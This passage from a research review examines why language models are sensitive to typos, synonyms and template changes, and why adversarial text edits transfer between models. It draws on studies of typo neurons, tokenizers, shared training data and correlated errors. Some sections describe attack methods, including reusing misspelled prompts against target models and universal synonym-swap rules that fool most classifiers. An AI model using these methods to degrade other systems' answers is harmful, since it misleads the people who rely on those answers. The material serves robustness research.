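| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
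| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.08 |

The average gap between scores on clean and misspelled text is 9.8 points with all neurons on and 9.4 without the typo neurons. Removing these neurons therefore makes the models worse on both kinds of text, but typos lower scores by about as much as before. In three of the four Qwen models the gap grew by four or five points, so some of their neurons may be more specialised, but Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Overall, the results fit better with neurons that help the model identify words in general, and become more active when a word is damaged, than with a dedicated typo circuit. Tsuji and colleagues say something similar, and concede that their method can't distinguish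 a neuron that repairs a typo from one that the typo has disturbed.

The attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer, give even less support. The heads that changed most when a word was misspelled tended to spread their attention over more of the prompt, as one would expect if they were gathering context. But in Gemma 2 27B, switching off the 1.5% of heads that changed most lowered accuracy on misspelled inputs from 0.95 to 0.67, while switching off the same number at random lowered it to 0.33. In the Llama models, accuracy fell to 0.18 or less whichever heads were off, so the comparison is uninformative. Switching off the most-changed heads lowered accuracy more than switching off random ones only in the smallest Gemma model and the two smallest Qwen models.

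### Repair from the rest of the prompt

Context makes some words easy to guess even when their letters are no help, as with "yar" in the question about Regina the novelist. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found that a small model could learn this kind of repair from undamaged data alone. They trained it on intact number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and it still got the next number right about half the time when 40% of the earlier numbers were missing or wrong.

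They also studied five ordinary language models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They ran each model on a prompt with scrambled or replaced words, pasted in representations from the undamaged prompt at chosen positions, and measured how much the correct token's score changed. Pasting had the most effect at the damaged words in early layers and at the undamaged words in later layers. By the final layers, almost all of the effect came from the last position, from which the model predicts its answer.

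Garg and Beck describe this as a two-phase process that all the models share, but much of the pattern follows from how any such model is built. Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only at the damaged words, so pasting at any other position changes nothing. After the last layer, only the final position affects the next token. The shared pattern is therefore weak evidence that models repair words in the same way. The architecture doesn't determine the depth at which the first phase changes to the second, and that depth varied from task to task.

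More surprisingly, failures are partly predictable after just one layer. Given one prompt that would fail and one that would succeed, a simple classifier using that layer's representation at the end of each prompt rated the first as more likely to fail 78% of the time. That figure combines lightly and heavily damaged prompts, so the classifier may have succeeded partly by detecting how much damage there was.

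### Models that read bytes

Some models, such as ByT5, read text one byte at a time instead of using word-sized tokens. To such a model, "young" is five units and "youneg" is six, with the original five still in the same order. This avoids odd splits, but the wrong letter remains. Kaplan and colleagues found that wrong letters did more than odd splits to prevent recovery, so a byte-level model should cope better with typos but not be immune to them.

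*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) builds each token's starting list of numbers from the bytes that spell the token, so tokens with similar spellings start with similar lists. On 110 pairs of prompts that differed by one wrong or swapped letter in an important word, the model's predictions changed 7.6% less than a standard model's, and the probability of its original most likely next token fell 11.8% less. These gains come from a single training run and are small, possibly because the tokenizer still cuts the misspelled word into different pieces, which similar starting lists can't undo.

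Byte-level models would also be useful targets in a transfer test, because they don't use a tokenizer to split words. If typos chosen to fool a model with a tokenizer harmed a byte-level model more than random typos did, the target's tokenization could not explain the extra harm. Neither of the two main transfer studies included a byte-level target.

### What this predicts for transfer

When an attacker reuses a misspelled prompt on a target model, that model's tokenizer splits the text again, possibly into different pieces. A typo that fools the source model because it produces misleading pieces should therefore transfer poorly, unless the target's tokenizer produces similar ones. A typo that removes information that can't be recovered from the rest of the prompt should transfer well, because every model lacks it. In a maths problem, the typo could obscure a name that appears only once or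 the noun for the things to be counted.

The typos that Gan and colleagues found could be used to test whether models share a way of repairing misspelled words from context. A researcher would blank out each edited word and measure how well another model guesses it from the rest of the question. If the models share this kind of repair, excess transfer should be largest for the words that are hardest to guess. The researcher would first have to remove the few edits that make the question unanswerable for people too.

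Gemma 2 seems to do more of its repair in early layers, and Llama 3 more in late layers, both in the study of typo neurons and in the work on single letters. In the typo-neuron study, Qwen 2.5 resembles Llama. If where the repair happens affects which typos do harm, typos should transfer better between Llama and Qwen than between either of them and Gemma. Differences in tokenizers and training data could produce the same result, so a test would have to account for them.

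The best evidence of transfer so far, from Mistral-7B to Vicuna-33B, doesn't test this difference. Vicuna is based on a Llama model, and Kaplan and colleagues found that Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B recover split words in a similar way. The nine points of excess transfer may therefore come from two models that handle split words unusually alike, and a Gemma model might lose fewer points on the same questions.

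## Why can two prompts with the same meaning get different answers?

When Leidinger and colleagues replaced "review" with "commentary" in their instructions, OPT 30B's accuracy on short film reviews fell by 16 points. Both words are common and correctly spelled, so an explanation that covers only misspelled words can't account for the drop.

### Room for interpretation

The two words may not mean quite the same thing, since a film commentary can also be a recording of the director talking over the film. But a difference in meaning should affect other models too, and "commentary" hardly affected the other four.

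Small changes of wording may also matter because a vague prompt allows several readings, and a change can tip the model towards one of them. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite each of 12,000 instructions in ten ways and another answer all 132,000 versions, including the originals. A third model scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores also had more consistent scores. Those with both high and consistent scores were more likely to contain technical terms such as "algorithm" and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast".

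Xie and colleagues conclude that specific wording leaves the model less to interpret. That is plausible, but high average scores and consistent scores are linked partly by arithmetic, because one bad answer lowers the average and increases the spread. If ten versions of an instruction each score 90, adding an eleventh that scores 35 lowers the average to 85 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 16. Some of the rewrites added unrelated background or deliberate ambiguity, so the versions weren't equally clear.

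*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) tests how vague prompts affect a model's internal representations, using simple classifiers to predict the correct answer from the representations at each layer. Prompts with minimal instructions made the answer harder to predict, especially on multiple-choice questions. A vague prompt therefore seems to do more than leave the answer format open. But vagueness explains only why several answers are possible, not why a particular synonym changes OPT 30B's answer.

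### A limit on how far the answer can move

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical explanation. Let h₀ and h₁ be the representations of two wordings at some layer. The rest of the model turns a representation h into a probability for the next token y, usually the letter of the correct answer. If h₀ and h₁ are close together, then

log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

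Here g is the gradient at h₀, which gives the rate at which the log probability changes as each number in h₀ changes. The dot means that we multiply each number in g by the matching number in h₁ − h₀ and add up the results. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curved function as a straight line near one point. By a standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side can't be larger than the product of two lengths:

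|g · (h₁ − h₀)| ≤ (length of g) × (distance between h₀ and h₁)

Suppose a representation has only two numbers and the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. If a new wording moves the representation a distance of 5 in any direction, the bound is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5.

| Move | Distance | Bound | Estimated change in log probability | An 80% answer becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, −4) | 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 7% |
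| (4, −3) | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 80% |

A high bound therefore allows a large change without making one likely. The gap between the bound and the estimated change is wider in real representations, which contain thousands of numbers. If a representation has n numbers and the move is unrelated to the direction of the gradient, the estimated change is typically about 1/√n of the bound, or about 2% for 3,000 numbers.

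### What Liu and Chu measured

Liu and Chu tested 11 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the largest with 4 billion parameters. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets into 12 templates. Some templates contain only the question, the options and "Answer:", while others begin with a sentence such as "You are a very helpful AI assistant."

In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between two wordings of a question grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but the bound on the difference between the two log probabilities still rose, as it did in every model. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, so the two log probabilities need not be equal.

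They also edited prompts and measured how far each kind of edit moved the representation. With one to three edits per prompt, typos usually moved it most, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms chosen by GPT-5.4. Moving the instruction to the front of the prompt moved it more than adding a word such as "carefully". The paper's main text reports that rearranging or adding text moves the representation more than replacing a word with a synonym, but its appendix reports the opposite, so it is unclear which has the larger effect.

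When Zhu and colleagues attacked instructions, synonyms did more harm than typos, although synonyms should have moved the model's representations less. This suggests that how far a change moves the representations is a poor guide to how much harm it does. The comparison is loose, because the synonyms came from a search and some changed the meaning.

Liu and Chu find that, within a model family, models with a higher average bound are also more sensitive. They measure sensitivity as the average difference in correctness between pairs of wordings. This supports the theory only modestly, because they tested just two or three models per family, and those models differ in size and ability as well as in their bounds.

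### Does the distance cause the change?

In their most direct test, Liu and Chu ran a model on one wording, replaced that wording's representation at a chosen layer with that of another wording, and let the model continue. They compared the result with an ordinary run of the second wording. Without the replacement, the correct answer's log probability differed between the two wordings by 2.49 on average in Qwen1.5 4B, about a twelvefold difference in probability.

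| Where they replaced the representation | Average difference in log probability | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| A quarter of the way through the layers | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The other models showed the same pattern. Liu and Chu take it as confirmation that distance causes sensitivity, but the pattern was almost inevitable. Everything a model does after a given layer depends only on its representations at that layer, so replacing all of them would have removed the whole difference. Some difference remained, so Liu and Chu apparently replaced only the last token's representation, and later layers could still use the other tokens from the first wording. A later replacement leaves fewer layers that can do this, and after the final layer the difference must be zero.

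The replacement also changes everything the representation contains, so it can't isolate the effect of distance. A better test would be to move the representation equally far in a random direction and check whether the answer changes as much. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an earlier experiment of this kind, which replaced a representation with either an imperfect reconstruction or a random one at the same distance. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions more, so distance alone doesn't determine the effect.

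Another problem is that the log probability of the correct letter can change a lot without changing the answer. Suppose a model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.60 and the next most likely letter 0.20. If a new template lowers these to 0.06 and 0.02, the log probability of the correct letter falls by 2.3, but that letter is still three times as likely as the other. The lost probability may have gone to other tokens, such as a line break or the word "The".

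This could easily happen with the 12 templates. Four end in "Answer:", which a letter would naturally follow, while five stop after the last option, where a letter is a less natural continuation. Liu and Chu also found that the log probability of a wrong option changed by about as much as that of the correct one, as we would expect if the letters' probabilities rose and fell together. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue more generally that prompt sensitivity may come more from evaluation methods than from the models.

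The same problem affects the finding that the template influences the correct letter's logit more than the question does. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Adding the same amount to every token's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a template can shift logits without affecting the answer.

### Do models push wordings apart?

The claim that language models push wordings apart rests on a contrast with an image classifier that Liu and Chu trained to sort photographs into ten classes. In most of the classifier's layers, images of the same class moved closer together. But Liu and Chu scaled every image representation to length 1 before measuring, so no distance could exceed 2. They can't have done this for the language models, where the distance reaches 70.

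The scaling matters because representations in language models get longer from layer to layer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains that each layer adds its output to what is already there. If these additions are independent and have length 1, the total after L layers has a length of about √L, or 5 after 25 layers. Later layers also tend to add more, since a small addition to a long representation would have little effect. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured a 4.3-fold increase in length in GPT-2 small, one of the models that Liu and Chu tested, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that the increase is often several orders of magnitude.

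Longer representations can be further apart even when they point in more similar directions. Two representations of length 10 at an angle of 20° are 3.5 apart. If their length grows to 100 and the angle narrows to 10°, they are 17.4 apart. But most current models rescale a representation before each layer uses it, so, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains, the next layer's output depends far more on the direction of its input than on the input's length.

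Length is less of a problem for the bound itself. If the rest of the model responds only to direction, doubling the length of both representations doubles the distance between them but halves the gradient, so their product stays the same. This may be why Liu and Chu found that, in some Pythia and GPT-2 models, the gradient jumped in the same layers where the distance suddenly dropped.

The bound still rises across the layers, but there is a simpler explanation for that too. When two prompts end in the same token, their representations of that token start out the same and diverge only as the model brings in information from earlier words. If the measurements cover only the last token, as the replacement test suggests, both the distance and the bound should rise as the model adds this information.

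Liu and Chu also don't report how far apart different questions are. If two wordings of one question are 70 apart and two unrelated questions are 200 apart, the model is still grouping prompts by meaning.

Jain and colleagues' findings and Liu and Chu's can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Jain and colleagues found that differences shrank over the course of training in all but the last layer, while Liu and Chu compared the layers of finished models. Suppose training reduces the difference from 4 to 2 in layer 5 and from 40 to 20 in layer 25. The difference has halved in both layers but is still ten times as large in layer 25.

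Both studies included typos, so the type of edit doesn't explain the disagreement. Jain and colleagues used far more of them, altering about half of the eligible tokens, compared with at most three words in the other study. They also averaged the shifts from many edits before measuring the length, so shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. But the spread of the shifts also shrank during training, so cancellation can't fully explain the decline. Measuring the angles between representations at every layer and at several stages of training would make the two results directly comparable.

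### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

The bound assumes that the model's output changes linearly between two representations, which is safe only over short distances. Liu and Chu justify this by assuming that prompts with the same meaning lie close together, but they also argue that models push such prompts far apart. They acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors. A reliable bound would use the largest gradient anywhere on the path between the two representations, since the gradient at the starting point might be unusually small.

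*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers took two prompts that differed only in the last word. They then moved the last token's representation after the first layer from its value in one prompt to its value in the other, in small steps. When the prompts called for different continuations, the output hardly changed at first, jumped partway along, then levelled off. The gradient at the start would have been close to zero there, so the supposed upper bound could be far smaller than the actual change.

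For similar endings, such as "breathtaking" and "spectacular", the output of the smallest Qwen2 model changed at a nearly constant rate, so the straight line was a fair approximation. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make finer distinctions even between similar prompts.

If a model's output is stable within regions of its representation space and changes sharply at their edges, that would help explain why most edits don't change the answer and a few do. A large shift in the representation has little effect if it stays inside a region, but a much smaller shift can cross an edge. Borderline questions would be those whose representations already lie near an edge. But Janiak and colleagues didn't study edits that turn a right answer into a wrong one, so nobody has shown that harmful synonyms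 work this way.

### Which words the answer depends on

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) suggests, as a conjecture, that small changes of wording activate different associations from training. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured something close to this by hiding words and recording the model's score for the correct answer. For two words, they define the joint effect as

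joint effect = score with both − score with only the first − score with only the second + score with neither

If the four scores are 3.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the joint effect is 2.3, so most of the benefit comes from having the words together. Larger groups of words follow the same pattern with more terms.

One of their questions was which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched the model's answer from right to wrong. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, but the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Even in examples where the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important effects changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, because such changes can cancel out.

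The method probably exaggerates this instability. A joint effect for four words combines 16 scores, so if each score has an independent error of the same size, the combined error is four times the error of a single score. Many of the prompts with hidden words are also unlike anything a user would write.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) compares five phrasings of an instruction to count repeated tokens, where the correct answer is 10. Llama 3.2 3B answered 14 to one phrasing, 8 to two others and 10 to the remaining two. Late in the model, the representations favored 10 over other numbers both for the phrasing that led to 14 and for one that led to 10. The model had apparently reached the right count for both phrasings and then lost it for one. No single mechanism explained the results for all five phrasings.

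Zhu and colleagues also suggest that altered words draw the model's attention away from the words that matter. They coloured each word by its influence on the loss, which they measured in two ways: by the length of the word's gradient, and by the change in the loss when the word is deleted. When a typo turned "Determine" into "Qetermine", the strongest colour moved from "awful", the key word in the review, to the misspelled word. They call this influence attention, but neither measure uses the model's attention weights.

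These pictures show where the loss is sensitive, but they don't establish why the answer changed. They come from cases chosen because the edit caused an error. Zhu and colleagues also saw the focus shift in cases where an edit corrected an error. For instance, adding the random-looking phrase "and true is true" drew more attention to the correct label.

The scaling can also mislead, because each prompt's scores always run from 0 to 1. If "awful" is the most influential word, with a raw score of 2, its scaled score is 1. If a misspelled word then scores 8 and the lowest score stays at 0, "awful" drops to 0.25 although its own influence hasn't changed. The evidence is also partly circular, because several of the attacks choose the words whose removal or alteration changes the output most, so the edited words are likely to be influential anyway. To show that the lost influence of "awful" causes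 the wrong answer, researchers would have to restore it inside the model and check whether the correct answer came back.

### How an early mistake spreads

A model that writes out its reasoning has many more chances to go wrong than one that answers with a single letter. If its top two choices for a token have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a tiny change in those probabilities is enough to reverse their order. The answers to the clean and edited prompts can then diverge, even if the edit has no further direct effect.

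Suppose a solution has ten steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each step right 98% of the time if the earlier ones are correct. It then solves 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of problems. If a typo lowers the success rate of the first step alone to 70%, the total falls to 0.70 × 0.98⁹ ≈ 58%. If the typo instead lowers every step to 95%, the total falls almost as far, to 60%, although no single step has become much harder. Correcting mistakes reduces the damage. If the model corrects half of its errors in the first step, the 58% rises to 71%.

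Jain and colleagues showed that a model can produce different solutions even when the letters of the prompt stay the same. They split programming problems into tokens in different ways and had OLMo-2-7B always output its most probable next token. The resulting programs differed, and the correct ones varied widely in structure. Unusual splits made many problems harder, but the model solved some problems only with an unusual split.

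In tests by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, typos lowered GPT-5.4's score more with its reasoning mode on than off. Longer reasoning may be one reason, though the model may also have had more points to lose in that mode. Spreading errors can't explain the differences Liu and Chu measured, because those differences concern only the next token.

Swapping the first steps of two solutions would show how much of the harm from typos happens early. For the question about Regina the novelist, a researcher could give the model the correctly spelled question followed by the muddled first step, and the misspelled question followed by a correct first step. If the model failed on the first combination and succeeded on the second, the typos would have caused the failure by spoiling the first step.

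## Do models fail alike because they share tokenizers and training data?

Separately built language models often share a tokenizer or training text. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, point out that Meta's OPT models reuse the tokenizer from OpenAI's GPT-2, and most developers train on text from the public web. A typo might fool two models because both tokenizers cut the misspelled word into the same misleading pieces, or because both models learned the same unreliable pattern from similar web pages. To tell which, researchers need models that differ in only one respect.

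### One difference at a time

Yuan and colleagues tried this with 63 text classifiers. Most were small networks of older types, either LSTMs, which read a text one piece at a time, or CNNs, which look at a few neighbouring pieces at once. The other three were BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT. All learned to sort news stories by topic or film reviews into positive and negative. Yuan and colleagues then used two attacks to swap in dictionary synonyms. PWWS replaces words greedily, much as TextFooler does. GA, a genetic algorithm, keeps many edited versions of a text and combines the most harmful ones.

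For each factor, they compared models that differed only in that factor, such as an LSTM with one layer and another with four. The table shows how far transfer fell, in percentage points, below the target's base transfer rate, which is the rate between two copies of the same model.

| What differed | News, PWWS | News, GA | Reviews, PWWS | Reviews, GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
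| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Word embeddings | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Size | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

A larger number means less transfer. If edits found on the target's twin fool it 60% of the time, and edits found on a model with different tokenization fool it 31% of the time, the entry is 29. Differences in tokenization reduced transfer most in all four columns, followed by differences in architecture, word embeddings (the lists of numbers a model first uses to represent words) and size. With GA, the reductions are only a few points. This could be because its edits transfer to almost any model, or because they seldom transfer even between twins.

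"Tokenization" here means whether a classifier reads whole words, single characters or both. Two current language models usually differ far less, because both read word fragments. The comparison also mixes tokenization with pretraining, because every classifier that read both words and characters started from ELMo, a set of representations pretrained on a large body of text. Only BERT and its relatives read fragments, and they also differ from the rest in architecture and training. These results don't isolate the effect of switching from one fragment tokenizer to another.

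In the raw PWWS results for news stories, edits found on one word-based classifier fooled others with different embeddings 39% to 49% of the time, but fooled character-based classifiers only 21% to 22% of the time. Edits found on character-based classifiers fooled other character-based classifiers 39% of the time.

Word-based classifiers probably fail alike partly because they can't tell unknown words apart. Yuan and colleagues report how much replacing "Storage" with various words in one headline lowered the score of the correct topic. For each word-based classifier, "entrepot", "storehouse" and "repositing" lowered the score by the same amount to two decimal places, which would be unlikely if the classifier knew these words. For the character-based classifiers, the amounts mostly differ. Searching for harmful substitutions on a word-based model may therefore reveal only that unknown words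 do harm. This effect would carry over to other word-based models, but not to models that read letters or word fragments.

### BERT and the older networks

PWWS edits also transferred better from BERT and its relatives to older networks, LSTMs and CNNs, than in the other direction. Edits found on the BERT group fooled LSTMs 36% of the time, while edits found on LSTMs fooled the BERT group 19% of the time. For CNNs, the figures were 35% and 17%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT's predictions depend on more of the words in a text, so changing a few has less effect, while the older networks rely on a handful of keywords.

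The gap is probably wider because the test used only texts that had fooled the source model. In a related test that changed at most 30% of the words, PWWS fooled BERT on 33% of news stories and an LSTM on 64%. Stories that fool a model as robust as BERT are likely to be borderline ones that many edits would make an LSTM misclassify. The LSTM's failures include many stories that only a weak model would get wrong. BERT can therefore look like a better source even if the two models share no particular weakness. Someone who searches for attacks on a small open model and uses them against a larger one is transferring them in the harder direction.

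### Rules that fool almost everything

Yuan and colleagues also looked for word swaps that fool nearly any classifier. They combined six models into an ensemble by averaging their outputs. They then measured how much replacing each word in the training texts with each of its synonyms lowered the ensemble's score for the correct label and raised its scores for the others. They averaged these changes over all texts with the same label to produce a ranked list of rules, such as "in a positive review, replace 'flaws' with 'flaw'". Anyone can apply the list to a new text without running the target model.

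When the rules replaced up to 30% of the words, they fooled the 63 models on an average of 69% of news stories and 88% of film reviews. PWWS, which ran the target model about 176 times per story and 98 times per review, reached 69% and 92%. Some of the edited stories fooled all 63 models. In one, lawmakers want to "contract" NASA's budget instead of "cut" it. Another changes "Nortel Networks" to "Nortel Web", so these edits don't always preserve the meaning.

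The rules exploit accidents in the training data. Judging by Yuan and colleagues' association scores, "toilet" appeared only in negative film reviews and "bathroom" only in positive ones, while "flaws" appeared only in positive reviews and "flaw" mostly in negative ones. In a small collection of reviews, a word that appears once or twice can easily end up with only one label. The printed formula can't exceed 2 when two labels are equally common, yet the reported scores reach 6.5, so only the direction of each association is safe to use.

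Yuan and colleagues built a second list of rules by counting words to find these accidental associations, without using any model. The rules fooled the 63 models on 40% of news stories and 79% of reviews. This is the study's best evidence that shared data causes transfer, but a comparison with random synonyms would make it stronger, since changing 30% of the words is likely to reduce any classifier's accuracy.

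However, all the classifiers for a task were trained on the same labelled texts, so the table has no row for training data, although it may matter more than any of the factors listed. In the early experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, digits altered to fool one network fooled a second network far less often when the second had been trained on different images.

### From classifiers to language models

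There are good reasons to doubt that the ranking of factors holds for current language models. They learn from an enormous amount of web text rather than a small labelled set of film reviews, so a chance association like the one with "toilet" would have to persist across all that text to have the same effect. The study also tested only synonyms, while the best evidence of transfer between language models comes from typos, which change the tokens much more.

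Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models of about one billion parameters with the same architecture, mixture of training text and starting values, changing only the tokenizer. They then tested the models on about 5,000 questions with misspellings, odd characters and other disturbances. The model that reads bytes and one with an unusual tokenizer called TokenMonster were much more robust than those with standard tokenizers. The byte-level model did this with much less training text. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, but a byte is a very small token, so the byte-level model got about 100 gigabytes of text while the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer got 471.

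These results establish that tokenizers affect how much damage an edit does, but they don't establish whether edits that damage one model also damage another. Nobody seems to have searched for typos that fool one of the 14 models and tried them on the other 13. Because the models have so much in common apart from their tokenizers, that experiment would measure fairly directly how much transfer depends on the tokenizer.

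The tokenizer and data explanations also overlap, because developers build tokenizers from text. As Altıntaş and colleagues note, a tokenizer built from web pages that often contain "teh" may give that typo its own token. A model trained on similar pages would then have many chances to learn what the token means.

### Patterns that people don't notice

The best-known argument that data causes transfer comes from image recognition. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary images contain patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people. A network trained only to be accurate will use these patterns just as it uses ears and tails. An attacker who alters one of them changes the network's answer, along with the answer of any other network that learned the same pattern from similar images.

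They define a feature as any number that one can calculate from an input. For a label y that is either +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if its sign tends to match the label:

average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst allowed change δ to each input:

average of [ smallest value of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature typically points to the correct label, but an attacker can shift it enough to point to the wrong one. For example, if a feature is typically 0.1 in the direction of the correct label and an attacker shifts it by 0.3 in the opposite direction, it ends up at −0.2.

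To check that networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues created a training set in which every label looked wrong. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and altered each one slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class. They then labelled the image with that class, so a picture that still looked like a cat might be labelled "dog". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

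With wrong labels chosen at random, the new network got 63.3% of the ordinary photographs right, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained network and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every image of a given class got the same wrong label, so all cats might be labeled as dogs. A network that learned from what people can see would then call ordinary cats dogs and get almost everything wrong. The new network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the slight alterations.

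To connect this with transfer, the researchers trained five network designs on the stricter set, which they had made using a network called ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from the set were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial images. This fits the theory, but a design that resembles ResNet-50 for any reason might both learn more from the set and be fooled more often, and five designs are too few to rule that out.

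### Some adversarial examples are just bugs

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also fool one network with images that don't use patterns other networks have learned. The attack alters an image to push one network's prediction towards a chosen wrong class and those of ten separately trained networks towards the correct one. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment with this attack, moving every class to the next one on the list. The table compares the results with those of a standard attack, in per cent.

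| Attack | Fooled the source | Fooled a separate network | Accuracy after training on the images, true labels | Accuracy after training on the images, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |

Nakkiran's images almost always fooled the network used to make them but almost never fooled a separate network. A network trained on these images learned their visible content, so it gave ordinary cat pictures the wrong label that the altered cat pictures had in training. Visible content also influenced training more than the hidden patterns did when the images were made with the standard attack, but the hidden patterns had more influence when Nakkiran limited the size of the alterations in a different way.

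In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features or that the data is solely responsible. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their view, because the images that didn't transfer were the ones that taught a new network nothing useful. That interpretation is reasonable, since Nakkiran's search avoided alterations that other networks would associate with the wrong class, and removing these shared patterns eliminated both transfer and useful learning. But the result also shows that a network can have many weaknesses of its own, so an attack that works on one model won't necessarily work on another.

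Shared data alone may not make models fail alike, either. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks in several ways on images that contained only the non-robust patterns. On one set of small photographs, a network trained with labels reached 65% of the accuracy it would have had with the original images, compared with 14% for a network trained to remove noise from images and 7% for one trained to match altered copies of the same image. Adversarial images also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways. Nearly all current language models learn by predicting the next token, so this shared training method could contribute to transfer along with shared data.

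### Rare words and loaded words

In text, a pattern that predicts the answer but means nothing to a reader could be the choice between "flaw" and "flaws", a stray space or an unusual spelling. An edit could exploit such patterns by introducing wording that is rare in the training text. Models have learned little about such wording, so they should be unsure and make different errors. An edit could also introduce wording tied to a particular answer, as "toilet" was tied to bad reviews. This should push models towards the same wrong answer.

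There is some direct evidence about rarity. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each GSM8K maths problem in ten versions with common words and ten with rarer ones. They estimated how common a sentence of K words was from the frequencies f of its words:

sentence frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K)^(1/K)

For each problem, they took the most and least common versions and kept the pair only if three annotators agreed that both had the original meaning. This left 738 problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

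| Model | Rarer words | Common words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7 | 68.7 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5 | 88.8 | 8.3 |

In Lu and colleagues' test, models from three companies each scored about eight points lower on problems written with rarer words, as we would expect if the same words are rare in all three companies' training text. But the rarer words were also more complex, and the common versions may have been closer to problems the models had memorised. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini usually solve far more of these problems, so something about the prompts or the scoring may have lowered their results. Lu and colleagues also report that whenever a model solved the rarer version, it solved the common one too. With 738 problems, ordinary variation between runs should have produced at least a few exceptions. Transfer also depends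 on whether the three models failed on the same problems, which we can't tell from the averages.

In terms of word frequency, a typo is an extremely rare word. If a sentence has ten words that each make up one in a thousand words of text, replacing one with a misspelling that makes up one in a billion cuts the geometric mean of the sentence's word frequencies to a quarter. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models prefer correct sentences to faulty ones, found that models scored much lower on rare words than on frequent ones.

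Gan and colleagues didn't measure how rare their extra spaces are in training text, but others could, because some developers publish the text they train on. If rarity explains transfer, typos that are common on the web, such as "teh", should have little effect on most models, while rare ones such as "object ve" should harm the performance of many. The evidence on loaded wording comes from small labelled datasets, and it isn't clear which of the associations found there also hold in web text.

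### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models often give the same wrong answers, as they would if they had learned the same misleading associations. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another set of questions, most with ten options, the researchers tested 349 models. When two of these were both wrong, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

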